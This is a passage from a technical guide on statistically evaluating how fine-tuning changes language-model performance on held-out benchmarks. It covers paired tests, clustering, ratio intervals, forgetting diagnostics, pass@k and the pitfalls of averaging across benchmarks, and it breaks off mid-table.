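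McNemar's test uses only the 50 questions whose result changed. If fine-tuning had no overall effect, each of these would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, and the chance of 35 or more losses would be 0.33%. Counting equally lopsided results in favour of gains doubles this to a two-sided p-value of 0.0066, so the fall is hard to explain by luck. Kübler and colleagues test only for losses because they are looking for damage from compression. Fine-tuning can plausibly help or hurt, so a two-sided test is the safer default.

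Whether a drop can be told from noise depends on how many answers changed as well as on the two scores. If the model had lost 80 correct answers and gained 60, the scores would still be 75% and 71%, but the standard error would be 2.4 points and the p-value about 0.11.

Readers without these counts can use a rule of thumb from Wang, based on many pairs of models. On tests with one answer per question, the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the standard error of a single score. By that rule, s1.1-7B's 1.0-point gain in English on MATH500 has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the true change could easily be zero or a small loss. The same model's 6.2-point fall in Telugu is about three standard errors and is probably real.

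Miller also gives a formula for the smallest true change that a test will detect four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level. With $K$ answers per question from each model, it is

$$\delta=2.8\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2+(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_t^2)/K}{N}}$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance across questions of the difference between the models' average results, and $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the variances of the base and fine-tuned models' repeated answers to the same question. With plausible values for these variances and 198 questions, the size of GPQA-Diamond, the smallest detectable change is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 with ten. Detecting a 3-point change takes about 970 questions if sampling noise is negligible, and nearly 3,900 with the same variances and one answer per question.

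For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that the scores of two typical models must differ by 11 points to be statistically distinguishable in an unpaired comparison. Using a paired comparison or averaging over repeated answers lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to 2–4.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove sampling noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and may only shift the noise into the variance between questions. For example, if a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across true-or-false questions, at temperature zero it always gives its more likely answer, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance with one answer per question was already 1/4, so it hasn't fallen, and averaging repeated answers can no longer reduce it.

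### Why eleven translations are not eleven tests

MATH500 in eleven languages gives 5,500 answers to only 500 different problems. A model that can't solve a problem in English will often fail at it in French too, so the answers are clustered by problem. Miller measured the effect of this clustering on MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 answers as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, while a formula that allowed for the clusters gave 1.62.

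With $m$ languages and an average correlation $\rho$ between answers to the same problem, clustering multiplies the variance by $1+(m-1)\rho$. The MGSM figures imply a correlation of about 0.28. If the eleven-language MATH500 had a similar correlation, its 5,500 answers would carry as much information as roughly 1,450 independent ones.

For a before-and-after comparison, the simplest remedy is to average the change across languages for each problem. The standard deviation of the resulting 500 averages, divided by $\sqrt{500}$, is the standard error of the overall change. The same applies to repeated attempts. Making 16 attempts at each of 30 AIME problems in eleven languages gives 5,280 answers but only 30 clusters, one per problem. With so few clusters, even the corrected formula is unreliable. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave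 accurate intervals on small tests.

### Intervals for a ratio of two gains

TI and MTI divide one noisy gain by another, so they need a different kind of interval. The statistician Edgar Fieller found a way to avoid dividing. Let $x$ be the held-out gain and $y$ the trained gain, with standard errors $s_x$ and $s_y$. If the true ratio is $\theta$, then $x-\theta y$ should be close to zero. The 95% interval contains every $\theta$ for which it is close enough:

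$$(x-\theta y)^2\le 1.96^2\left(s_x^2+\theta^2s_y^2\right)$$

This version assumes that the errors in the two gains are uncorrelated. If they are correlated, the right-hand bracket needs an extra term, $-2\theta$ times their covariance. For very large $\theta$, the left side is roughly $\theta^2y^2$ and the right side is roughly $1.96^2\theta^2s_y^2$. If $|y|$ is less than $1.96s_y$, the right side is larger for all sufficiently large $\theta$, so the interval includes arbitrarily large ratios. The interval is therefore unbounded whenever the trained gain isn't significantly different from zero.

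Yang and colleagues' results provide two examples. The limits are approximate because the standard errors come from Wang's rule of thumb and the calculation treats the base scores as exact.

| Model and language | Gain in English (points) | Gain in the other language (points) | MTI | 95% interval for MTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, Thai | +1.0 | +7.6 | 11.41 | above 1.8 or below −3.5 |
| RL on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Japanese | +4.4 | +6.2 | 2.0 | 0.5 to 15 |

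The Thai interval looks odd because the true change in English could be a small gain or a small loss. Thai almost certainly improved, so the ratio is large and positive if English gained, and large and negative if it lost. In the second row, English gained just enough to make the interval finite, but the interval is still too wide to show whether Japanese gained proportionally more or less than English.

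With question-by-question results, evaluators can bootstrap the ratio instead:

1. Draw 500 problems at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and keep each problem's results from both models in every language together.
2. Recalculate both gains and their ratio.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that covers the middle 95% of the ratios.

That range is always finite, even when the true interval is not, so it also helps to count how often the trained gain is zero or negative. For s1.1-7B this would happen in about 30% of the draws. If it happens in more than 2 or 3% of them, the ratio isn't worth reporting. Evaluators who only want to know whether another language gained proportionally more than English can bootstrap the difference between the two relative gains, which avoids dividing by a trained gain that may be close to zero.

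### Testing a hundred cells at once

Ten tasks in ten languages make a hundred cells. If fine-tuning changed nothing and evaluators tested each cell at the 5% level, about five would look significant. If the cells are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.4%. Flagging every drop of more than one point can produce even more false alarms. On the invented 500-question test, if a tenth of the answers changed and gains and losses were equally likely, the score would fall by more than one point about a quarter of the time.

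The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With a hundred cells, a change is significant only if its p-value is below 0.0005, which requires a change of about 3.5 standard errors. If the standard error is 1.4 points, the smallest significant loss rises from 2.8 points to 4.9, so the correction will miss real losses. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.0005, and flags every cell up to that point. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cells to 5%, which suits a search for languages that need a closer look.

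Another option is to run fewer tests. Harmon and colleagues evaluated almost 30 combinations of model and training on close to 100 subdomains each, which makes nearly 3,000 comparisons. Testing each one at the 5% level would have produced around 150 false alarms. They merged the subdomains into nine groups, partly because the subdomains in each group showed similar patterns of forgetting. Grouping by results can make chance patterns look systematic, so it is better to choose the groups before seeing any scores.

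Kübler and colleagues combine results across benchmarks in three ways. One test pools the lost and gained questions from all benchmarks. Another takes the benchmark with the largest standardised drop and simulates how large the largest drop would be if each changed answer were equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The third, Fisher's method, combines the benchmarks' separate p-values. For one compressed Llama model, accuracy fell by only 0.11 points overall and the pooled p-value was 0.21, but the other two tests gave p-values of about 0.013. Those two results remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for three tests, which suggests that the loss is concentrated in a few benchmarks.

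These methods assume that the benchmarks are independent, so they don't suit translations of a single test. For those, evaluators can toss a coin for each problem and, on heads, swap the two models' results on it in every language at once. They then record the largest drop in any language. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large a drop chance alone can produce.

### Failing to find a loss and ruling one out

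Suppose that, on a 500-question test, a fine-tuned model misses 27 questions its base model got right and answers 23 its base model got wrong. Its score falls by 0.8 points, with a standard error of 1.4. This is not a statistically significant loss, but the true loss could still be 3 points. If the test set is small enough, the measured loss will almost never be significant, however much damage the training did.

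To show that a loss is small, evaluators need a non-inferiority test. They decide beforehand on the largest loss they would accept, such as one point. They then add 1.645 standard errors to the measured loss, which gives the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval. If the result is below one point, the data rule out a larger loss at that confidence level. The table applies this test to the invented example and to three compressed models that Kübler and colleagues tested on more than 20,000 questions each. "FP8" means that the model stores some of its numbers in 8 bits, and "cache" means that those numbers are its stored record of the text so far.

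| Model | Measured loss (points) | Standard error | Largest plausible loss | Significant loss? | Shown to lose less than 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, 500 questions | 0.8 | 1.4 | 3.1 | No | No |
| Llama 8B, FP8 | −0.04 | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | Yes |
| Llama 70B, FP8 cache | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.52 | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 8B, FP8 cache | 0.79 | 0.19 | 1.10 | Yes | No |

The 70B model in the third row got worse, but by an amount that many users would accept. The first two models both show "no significant loss", but only the second result is reassuring. These are average losses over several benchmarks, so a model could pass and still have lost more than a point on one benchmark.

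If the true change is zero and 10% of the answers flip, a test needs about 6,200 questions to rule out a one-point loss four times out of five. It needs about 13,000 if 21% flip, as Kübler and colleagues found when they compared a Llama 8B model with a pruned and retrained version. A 500-question benchmark can reveal a large loss in Swahili, but it can't show that the Swahili score stayed within a point of the base model's.

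## Finding out why a score is negative

One of the SFT models that Huan and colleagues trained on mathematics fell from 35.7% to 2.3% on HaluEval and from 10.0% to 1.7% on CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage. In HaluEval, the model has to judge whether or not a text contains an invented claim, so guessing would score about 50%. Losing the ability to make that judgement can't by itself explain a score of 2.3%.

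A held-out score can fall because the model has lost an ability, but also because the marking program failed to recognise correct answers or the prompt no longer elicits an ability the model still has. These other explanations are mostly much easier to test than the loss of an ability, so they are worth ruling out first.

### Right answers that don't count

Huan and colleagues also tested Qwen3-14B, Alibaba's own post-trained model, which can reason at length before answering ("thinking") or answer directly. All figures are percentages:

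| Test | Direct answer | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 82.2 | 92.0 |
| HaluEval | 70.7 | 5.5 |
| CoQA | 44.1 | 2.6 |
| IFEval | 90.5 | 42.9 |
| MC-TACO | 74.9 | 66.1 |

The weights are the same in both columns, so the 65-point difference on HaluEval can't come from lost knowledge. Perhaps the marking program was designed for short answers and received the start of a long deliberation. The same problem may have lowered the SFT model's scores, but Huan and colleagues did not test whether format caused those falls. Long deliberation probably doesn't fully explain them, because the copy trained on solutions without thinking fell almost as far, to 3.3% on HaluEval and 5.3% on CoQA.

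OpenThinker2-7B scored 0.1% on HaluEval, down from 64.6% for its base model, so almost all of its outputs must have contained no answer that the program could read.

If evaluators record how often the program found an answer, they can split the change in score into two parts. Let $r$ be the share of outputs with a readable answer and $a$ the share of those answers that are right, so that the score is $ra$. With subscripts $b$ for the base model and $t$ for the fine-tuned one,

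$$r_ta_t-r_ba_b=(r_t-r_b)\,\frac{a_b+a_t}{2}+(a_t-a_b)\,\frac{r_b+r_t}{2}$$

Suppose the base model gives readable answers to 95% of questions and 60% of those answers are right, while for the fine-tuned model the figures are 50% and 64%. The score falls from 57% to 32%. Readability accounts for −27.9 points of the change and correctness for +2.9. This split is only a first estimate, because the questions with readable answers may be easier than the rest.

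Reading a sample of the outputs shows what went wrong. In one example from Huan and colleagues, the model had to repeat the request word for word before writing anything else, then write a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets. The SFT model began with "Okay" instead, then repeated itself for more than 3,000 tokens, at one point writing "This is a bit of a loop", and never finished an email. The RL model repeated the request and wrote a usable email, but with an ordinary subject line instead of the bracketed title.

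The SFT model's response contains no email, so no marking program could find one. The model may still be able to write one, but a user who sends this prompt gets nothing useful. It therefore helps to count unfinished answers separately from finished answers that the program missed. If many of the unfinished answers stop at the token limit, a higher limit is the next thing to try.

Harmon and colleagues read individual outputs from many models and found many of the missed answers. Code-trained models sometimes wrote a program that stored the right answer in a variable and printed it. The OpenCodeReasoner models tended to reply with a number when the options were numbers and a letter was required. The mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct sometimes produced random text in several languages.

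To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues had another language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, extract the answers again. The apparent forgetting of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct shrank, but the overall trends across models stayed the same, so failed extraction explained some of the most extreme results but not forgetting in general. The method could be too lenient because the extracting model was given the correct answer along with the response, and might extract that answer from an ambiguous response. Hiding the correct answer until after extraction avoids this problem.

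A multilingual score can also fall because the model replies in a language other than the one the prompt asked for. On MATH500, Yang and colleagues measured an off-target rate (the share of replies in the wrong language) of 0.18% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 60.75% for OpenThinker3-7B, which another team fine-tuned from it. OpenThinker3-7B's rate was between 59% and 64% on the other three tests.

An off-target rate like that would be disastrous on a translation test, but it matters less on MATH500 because a number is the same in every language. OpenThinker3-7B's average accuracy over the eleven languages rose from 50.91% to 56.04%. Spanish gained almost 13 points, while Bengali fell from 37.6% to 17.0%. The high off-target rate is a reason to look at the Bengali outputs, but it doesn't explain the fall. Yang and colleagues also used prompts that pushed each model to reason in the language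 of the question. Rerunning the Bengali test with reasoning in English would show whether the model had become worse at mathematics or only at doing it in Bengali.

Language-detection software can make mistakes too. Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo has an off-target rate of 4% on MATH500 and 77% on the 2024 AIME. Either the model switched languages on the harder problems or the detector misclassified responses full of symbols. Reading the responses for a few minutes would probably show which happened.

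### Abilities that the prompt no longer calls up

A prompt rarely states everything about the task, so the model's answer depends partly on what kind of task the prompt resembles. After training on code, a model may respond to an ordinary question as if it were a programming exercise. If responses to the wrong task earn nothing, the chance of a right answer is

$$P(\text{right})=P(\text{intended task}\mid\text{prompt})\times P(\text{right}\mid\text{intended task})$$

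A model that attempts the intended task 90% of the time and succeeds in 70% of those attempts scores 63%. If fine-tuning lowers the attempt rate to 40% but the model still succeeds in 70% of its attempts, the score drops to 28%, even though the model is as good at the task as before.

In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024), Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan argued that much apparent forgetting happens this way. They rewrote prompts to look less like the fine-tuning data but need the same ability, for example by translating them from English into another language, and some of the lost abilities came back.

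Harmon and colleagues saw a similar effect with worked examples. Versions of Qwen2.5 specialised in code or mathematics seemed to have forgotten far more general knowledge when the prompt had no worked examples than when it had some. Both the base model and the fine-tuned model need to be tested with the new prompt, because worked examples often raise the base model's score too (see "Choosing the base model, the held-out tests and the prompts").

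When no prompt brings the score back, a little retraining may. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested this with invented people, so that they knew exactly which facts the model had seen:

1. They pretrained a model on short biographies of 100,000 people, with details such as birthday, university and employer.
2. They fine-tuned it to answer questions about the same people, until it got nearly all of them right.
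3. They fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.
4. They took the model from various points in step 3, retrained it once through the questions about half of the original people, and tested it on the other half.

The retrained models got nearly 100% of the held-back questions right when retraining started from the model after the first 150 steps, and 96% when it started from the model at the end of step 3. Retraining on one person's birthday can't teach the model another's, so the facts must have survived in the weights. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They measured the fall by the first token of each answer and the recovery by the whole answer. Getting the whole answer right is harder, so this difference makes the recovery look smaller, if anything.

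The same test is harder to interpret on an ordinary benchmark. If a model translates better after brief retraining on half of a translation test, it may have recovered an old ability or learned a new one, because training on some sentences helps with others. One control is to retrain the base model in the same way. If both models then score about the same, the fine-tuned model's drop was probably superficial. A stricter control uses a similar model that never had the ability. If the fine-tuned model improves much faster than that one, it must have kept some of the ability.

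### Shifts inside the model

Researchers have also looked for damage inside the model. An influential early paper, *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022), studied image classifiers. To adapt a pretrained network to new categories, developers usually add a new output layer with random weights. Because this layer is wrong at first, it passes misleading corrections back through the network, which distort its features, the internal patterns it detects. On images unlike the training data, full fine-tuning therefore did worse than training only the output layer, although it did better on images that resembled the training data. Training the new layer first and the whole network afterwards reduced the damage. Language models usually keep their old output layer during fine-tuning, so this mechanism doesn't carry over directly.

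Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, propose a mechanism for language models. They pretrained a small model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, with no answers in common. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers came from the same pool as B's. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered even though A never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined.

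Their explanation starts from the fact that questions of one type resemble each other inside the model. "The hometown of [name] is" produces similar internal states whatever the name. In a simplified model of memory, let $\alpha$ be the share of structure that the questions have in common, $h$ the internal state for an old fact and $\bar\delta$ the average gradient of the error on the new facts. Training then moves every old state in nearly the same way:

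$$\frac{dh}{dt}\approx-\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

Since all the new answers come from one pool, this common shift favours that pool over A's answers. But the old states keep their positions relative to each other, so the facts are still there. Later, the model has to tell the new people apart. The common shift makes this harder because a normalisation layer, which every transformer has, fixes the overall size of the internal state, so the shift leaves less room for the details of each person. Training therefore reverses the shift, and recall of A recovers. Throughout, small changes specific to each fact build up and cause the slow decline at the end.

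When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common part of the change from the small model's outputs, the collapse vanished and only the slow decline remained. They then tried a similar correction on a real pretrained model, OLMo 2 1B. For each weight matrix, they took the difference between its values before and after fine-tuning and used singular value decomposition to write it as a sum of simple components:

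$$W_t-W_b=\sigma_1u_1v_1^\top+\sigma_2u_2v_2^\top+\dots$$

Removing only the first component, which is the largest, brought back most of the old facts. Removing a random component of the same size had no effect, so the recovery didn't come simply from making the update smaller. Removing the first component also lowered recall of the new facts. But once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited model recalled more old facts than the unedited one did at the same accuracy on new facts, so the edit did more than return the model to an earlier point in training.

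Without the edit, OLMo's recall recovered when the new facts were about invented people with random employers and cities, but not when they were about real products and their makers, where the type of product gives a clue to the type of company. Palit and colleagues suggest that the common shift stays useful for the product facts, so training never reverses it. They tested only one pretrained model, and the two sets of facts also differ in other ways. Whatever the explanation, a drop measured at one checkpoint may be much smaller a few thousand steps later, so it is worth testing several.

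**Divergence from the base model.** A simpler approach is to measure how far the fine-tuned model's outputs have moved from its base. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next token:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

If the base model gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 30%, and the fine-tuned model gives them 90% and 10%, the fine-tuned model's divergence from the base model is 0.12. The divergence is zero when both models give the same probabilities.

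On IFEval, Huan and colleagues measured a divergence of 0.283 for the model they trained by SFT without thinking and 0.019 for the RL model. The first had lost 27.8 points on that test and the second had gained 0.8. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that divergence measured on the new task predicted how much a model forgot of its old ones. That is convenient, because it needs no held-out tests at all. (Whether RL generally loses less than SFT is a question for "Comparing training methods by how well they transfer".)

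Huan and colleagues also measured how far the average internal state moved, using principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce each state to its two main directions of variation. They conclude that RL keeps these states more stable and so protects general abilities. But the size of the shift is a poor guide to the size of the loss, as a comparison of their shifts with the changes in average score shows:

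| Base model | Fine-tuned model | PCA shift, non-reasoning tests | Change in average score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | RL | 36.9 | +7.6 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT with thinking | 38.2 | −24.5 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT without thinking | 113.7 | −16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | LIMO-32B | 7.5 | −3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | s1.1-32B | 7.5 | −17.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | OpenThinker2-32B | 726.8 | −22.1 |

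The size of the shift does not predict the change in score among these models. The RL model and the SFT model with thinking shifted by almost the same amount, but one gained and the other lost heavily. The SFT model without thinking shifted three times as far, yet lost less than the one with thinking. LIMO-32B and s1.1-32B have the same shift and very different losses. Averaging also hides movement, because states that shift in opposite directions cancel out.

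Even a measure that predicts losses well doesn't show what caused them. A model that has learned to begin every answer with "Okay, let's see" diverges a lot from its base without forgetting anything. Counts of changed tokens are even harder to interpret. In the email example, Huan and colleagues found that 158 tokens in the SFT model's response had shifted in rank relative to the base model, compared with 14 in the RL model's. But the SFT response was many times longer, so the proportion of shifted tokens may be similar in both.

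*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) describes a way to predict transfer before fine-tuning. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal states into more interpretable features, to estimate which features will shift and how they relate to other domains. The predictions had a correlation above 0.75 with the actual score changes. A correlation of 0.75 accounts for about 56% of the variation, so the predictions are good enough for choosing which held-out tests to run first but not for skipping them.

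### Habits learned from the training data

A model also learns habits from its training data that have nothing to do with the subject, such as the usual answer length and the most common label. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B separately on nine datasets and tested each version on all the tasks. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights.

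Some of the largest losses were on Flipkart, a set of product reviews that the model has to label as positive, neutral or negative. About 81% of the reviews are positive, 14% negative and 5% neutral, which gives some useful reference points:

| Model or rule | Flipkart score (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 63.55 |
| Fine-tuned on MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 5.85 |
| Fine-tuned on PAWS (do two sentences mean the same?) | 12.10 |
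| Fine-tuned on toxic and harmless text | 83.90 |
| Fine-tuned on IMDB film reviews | 85.55 |
| Always answer "positive" | about 81 |
| Always answer "negative" | about 14 |
| Always answer "neutral" | about 5 |

The MNLI model's 5.85% is close to what it would get by calling every review neutral. "Neutral" is also one of MNLI's three labels, so fine-tuning may have left the model biased towards that answer. A table of predicted against true labels would confirm or refute this in minutes. The same check is worth making on apparent successes. The model trained on toxic text scores less than three points higher on sentiment analysis than always answering "positive" would, even though the training seems to have improved its score by 20 points.

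Balanced accuracy is a fairer score for such tests. It averages the share of right answers within each label, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 33% on a three-label test.

Krishna and colleagues also changed the label balance directly, by making a version of the Flipkart training data in which half the reviews were negative. They trained a model on each version and tested both on IMDB, where positive and negative reviews are equally common. The base model scored 51.45%. Training on the original, lopsided data raised this to 77.15%, but training on the more balanced data raised it only to 57.80%. The second model labelled far too many film reviews negative, possibly because negative Flipkart reviews tend to be longer than positive ones. The model may have learned to treat length as a sign of a negative review, and film reviews are long whether or not the writer liked the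 film.

Their evidence on answer length is weaker. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, needs solutions of several steps. Training on code, with answers of similar length, raised the GSM8K score by 9.40 points, while training on short arithmetic answers raised it by only 3.64. Krishna and colleagues suggest that matching GSM8K's answer length helped. However, code differs from arithmetic in many other ways, and training on Flipkart's one-word labels raised the score by 4.81 points, more than arithmetic did. Isolating the effect of length would require training on short and long solutions to the same problems.

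Training on a narrow range of subjects may also contribute to a negative score. Harmon and colleagues found more forgetting in reasoning models trained on only one or two fields, such as mathematics or code, than in models trained on a mixture. The losses were largest in culture, liberal arts and general knowledge. The study compared existing models that also differed in their bases and amounts of data, so the evidence is only suggestive. Repeating the run with some general material mixed in would test this directly, but it means paying for the training again, so it belongs late in an investigation.

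### One attempt or many

A fine-tuned model may give right answers more often on the problems it can solve while losing the ability to solve others. Scores based on one attempt per problem can hide this. The usual way to look for it is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If a model makes $n$ attempts at a problem and $c$ of them are right, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

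The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ attempts that are all wrong. For example, with 16 attempts, two of them right, and $k=4$, the fraction is 1,001/1,820, or 55%, so pass@4 is 45%. Evaluators calculate pass@$k$ for each problem and average the results.

In an invented test of ten problems, the base model has a 30% chance of solving each problem on each attempt. The fine-tuned model solves six of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the other four.

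| Attempts per problem | Base model (%) | Fine-tuned model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 54.0 |
| 2 | 51.0 | 59.4 |
| 3 | 65.7 | 59.9 |
| 8 | 94.2 | 60.0 |

Fine-tuning looks like a gain of 24 points when the model gets one attempt, but a loss of 34 points when it gets eight. Someone who reads only the first answer should choose the fine-tuned model, but a programmer who can test eight candidate solutions automatically should choose the base model.

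In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in real models. RL-trained models did better than their base models with one attempt but worse with many. They concluded that the RL methods of the time mostly made models more likely to find solutions that the base model could already find.

In a reply later that year, Wen and colleagues pointed out that a base model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right final answer through faulty reasoning. When they also required the reasoning to be correct, the RL-trained models kept their lead. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, described earlier, also shows in controlled experiments that RL can widen the range of problems a model can solve under the right conditions. Because RL does not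 always narrow this range, it makes sense to test each model for narrowing.

Lucky guesses make pass@k useless on multiple-choice tests unless $k$ is very small. On a four-option test, random guessing gives a pass@16 of 99%. A better measure for such tests is the number of questions that a model gets right in, say, at least 12 of 16 attempts.

When a held-out score has fallen, pass@k helps to show whether the fine-tuned model can still produce the right answers. If the single-attempt score is down but pass@16 is unchanged, the model can still produce them but is less likely to on any one attempt. If pass@16 is down too, it helps to count the different answers among the 16 attempts. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time may do better at a higher sampling temperature, so each model should be tried at several temperatures before concluding that it can't solve the problem.

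### A sequence of checks

Suppose a base model scores 62% on a free-answer test and its fine-tuned version scores 38%. The invented figures below show how the explanation can change as the checks require more resources. Each check is the same for both models.

| Check | Base (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 62 | 38 | 24 |
| Extract the answers again from the stored outputs | 63 | 47 | 16 |
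| Add worked examples to the prompt | 65 | 56 | 9 |
| Allow 16 attempts (pass@16) | 88 | 86 | 2 |
| Retrain briefly, then test on new questions | 67 | 66 | 1 |

1. **Read the outputs.** Start with about 50 questions that only the base model got right. Sort the fine-tuned model's failures into missed answers, unfinished answers, answers in the wrong language and answers that are simply wrong.
2. **Extract again.** Use a more flexible program or a language model that can't see the correct answers. Here this removes a third of the gap. If many answers are unfinished, raise the token limit and rerun both models.
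3. **Change the prompt.** Try worked examples, a plainer instruction and, on multilingual tests, permission to reason in English. In the example the gap shrinks to 9 points, so part of the original loss depended on the wording.
4. **Compare many attempts.** A gap of 2 points at pass@16 means that the fine-tuned model can still reach nearly all the answers its base can.
5. **Retrain briefly.** Give both models the same short training on similar questions and test them on others. If they end up level, as they do here, the fine-tuned model has lost very little that a short course of training can't restore.
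6. **Consider real loss.** If a gap well beyond the noise had survived all of these checks, the fine-tuned model would probably have lost the ability. Comparing its speed of relearning with that of a model that never had the ability would show whether anything was left.

The original 24-point loss still belongs in the results, because anyone who uses the model with the original prompt and marking program will run into it.

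## Averaging over benchmarks

Most transfer studies test a fine-tuned model on several held-out benchmarks and average the changes in score. In published results, this average has been strongly positive even when scores fell on half the benchmarks, and clearly negative even when the score on a typical benchmark hardly changed.

An unweighted average treats every benchmark as equally important. Few users have needs that match that, and it causes trouble when two benchmarks measure nearly the same thing. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, examined the six scores that the Open LLM Leaderboard averaged for 4,576 models. Two of them, BBH and MMLU-Pro, had a correlation of 0.96, so the leaderboard in effect counted one result twice. To measure such overlap, they use the effective dimensionality

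$$\text{ED}=\frac{1}{p_1^2+p_2^2+\dots}$$

where $p_1$, $p_2$ and so on are the shares of the total variation that lie along each independent direction in which the models differ. For two tests with equal spread and correlation $\rho$, this works out at $2/(1+\rho^2)$, so BBH and MMLU-Pro amount to about 1.04 tests. All six scores together had an effective dimensionality of 1.7. When Sha and Zhao gave the six benchmarks random weights, the top model changed 38% of the time.

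These correlations come from comparing different models, many of which differ mainly in size, so they don't show whether fine-tuning changes scores on two benchmarks in the same way. To test this, evaluators need to correlate the changes in score between each base model and its fine-tuned version, rather than the scores themselves.

Averaging also lets a gain on one benchmark offset a loss on another. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a Llama 8B model fine-tuned on school mathematics. On the safety benchmark SORRY-Bench, it gave harmful answers much less often than its base model, but on another, BeaverTails-Intent, it gave them more often. Averaging the two results would hide the increase from anyone whose users send requests like those in BeaverTails-Intent.

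The remaining assumption is that one unit of change means the same on every benchmark. With relative gains, it often doesn't.

### Averaging the gains or the scores

In this invented example, a model doubles its score on one test and loses half its score on another:

| | Test A | Test B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (%) | 10 | 80 | 45 |
| Fine-tuned model (%) | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Relative gain | +100% | −50% | +25% |

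Averaging the two relative gains gives +25%. Averaging the scores before calculating the relative gain gives −33%, because 30 is a third less than 45. The two methods differ in how they weight the tests. With $r_i$ as the relative gain on benchmark $i$,

$$\frac{\sum_i(t_i-b_i)}{\sum_i b_i}=\sum_i\frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}\,r_i$$

The relative gain of the averages is an average of the tests' relative gains, weighted by base score. The plain mean of relative gains weights the tests equally, so one point on test A counts eight times as much as one point on test B.

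The plain mean also gives contradictory results when the baseline is switched. If the fine-tuned model is the baseline, the base model's score is 50% lower on test A and 100% higher on test B, which again averages +25%, so each model appears to be 25% better than the other.

Computer engineers ran into this problem when they compared processors by their speed relative to a reference machine. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, argued that the arithmetic mean of such ratios leads to mistaken conclusions and recommended the geometric mean. In the example, the ratios of new to old scores are 2 and 0.5, so the geometric mean is $\sqrt{2\times0.5}=1$, which means no change, whichever model is the baseline.

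Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". He took an example from Fleming and Wallace in which one processor needs 20 seconds for one program and 40 for another, while a second needs 10 and 80. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the first averages 28 seconds and the second 38. Yet the geometric means with the same weights are 26.4 and 23.0, which makes the slower processor look faster. Smith's rule is to combine the raw results before dividing by the baseline.

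Smith's argument works because seconds add up to something the user cares about. Right answers do too, if the user knows roughly what mix of questions the model will face. A weighted average of the scores, taken before any division, then estimates how often the model will be right. Without a known mix, no formula can supply the weights. Another drawback of the geometric mean for language models is that a single score of zero after fine-tuning makes the whole average zero.

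### One benchmark behind a score of +741

The highest Transferability Index in the controlled study by Huan and colleagues belongs to the copy of Qwen3-14B-Base trained by SFT on solutions without thinking. Its TI for "other reasoning" is +741.5. The small gain in mathematics explains part of that (see "Dividing the gain elsewhere by the gain on the trained task"), and a single benchmark explains the rest:

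| Benchmark | Before → after (%) | Change (points) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 → 48.7 | +6.1 | +14% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 → 23.5 | −6.2 | −21% |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 37.6 → 35.0 | −2.6 | −7% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 → 69.3 | +58.6 | +548% |

A leave-one-out check makes this kind of dependence visible. It recalculates the average once for each benchmark, with that benchmark missing. These are the TIs for all three copies of the model, worked out from the published scores:

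| Benchmark left out | SFT without thinking | SFT with thinking | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +741 | +86 | +84 |
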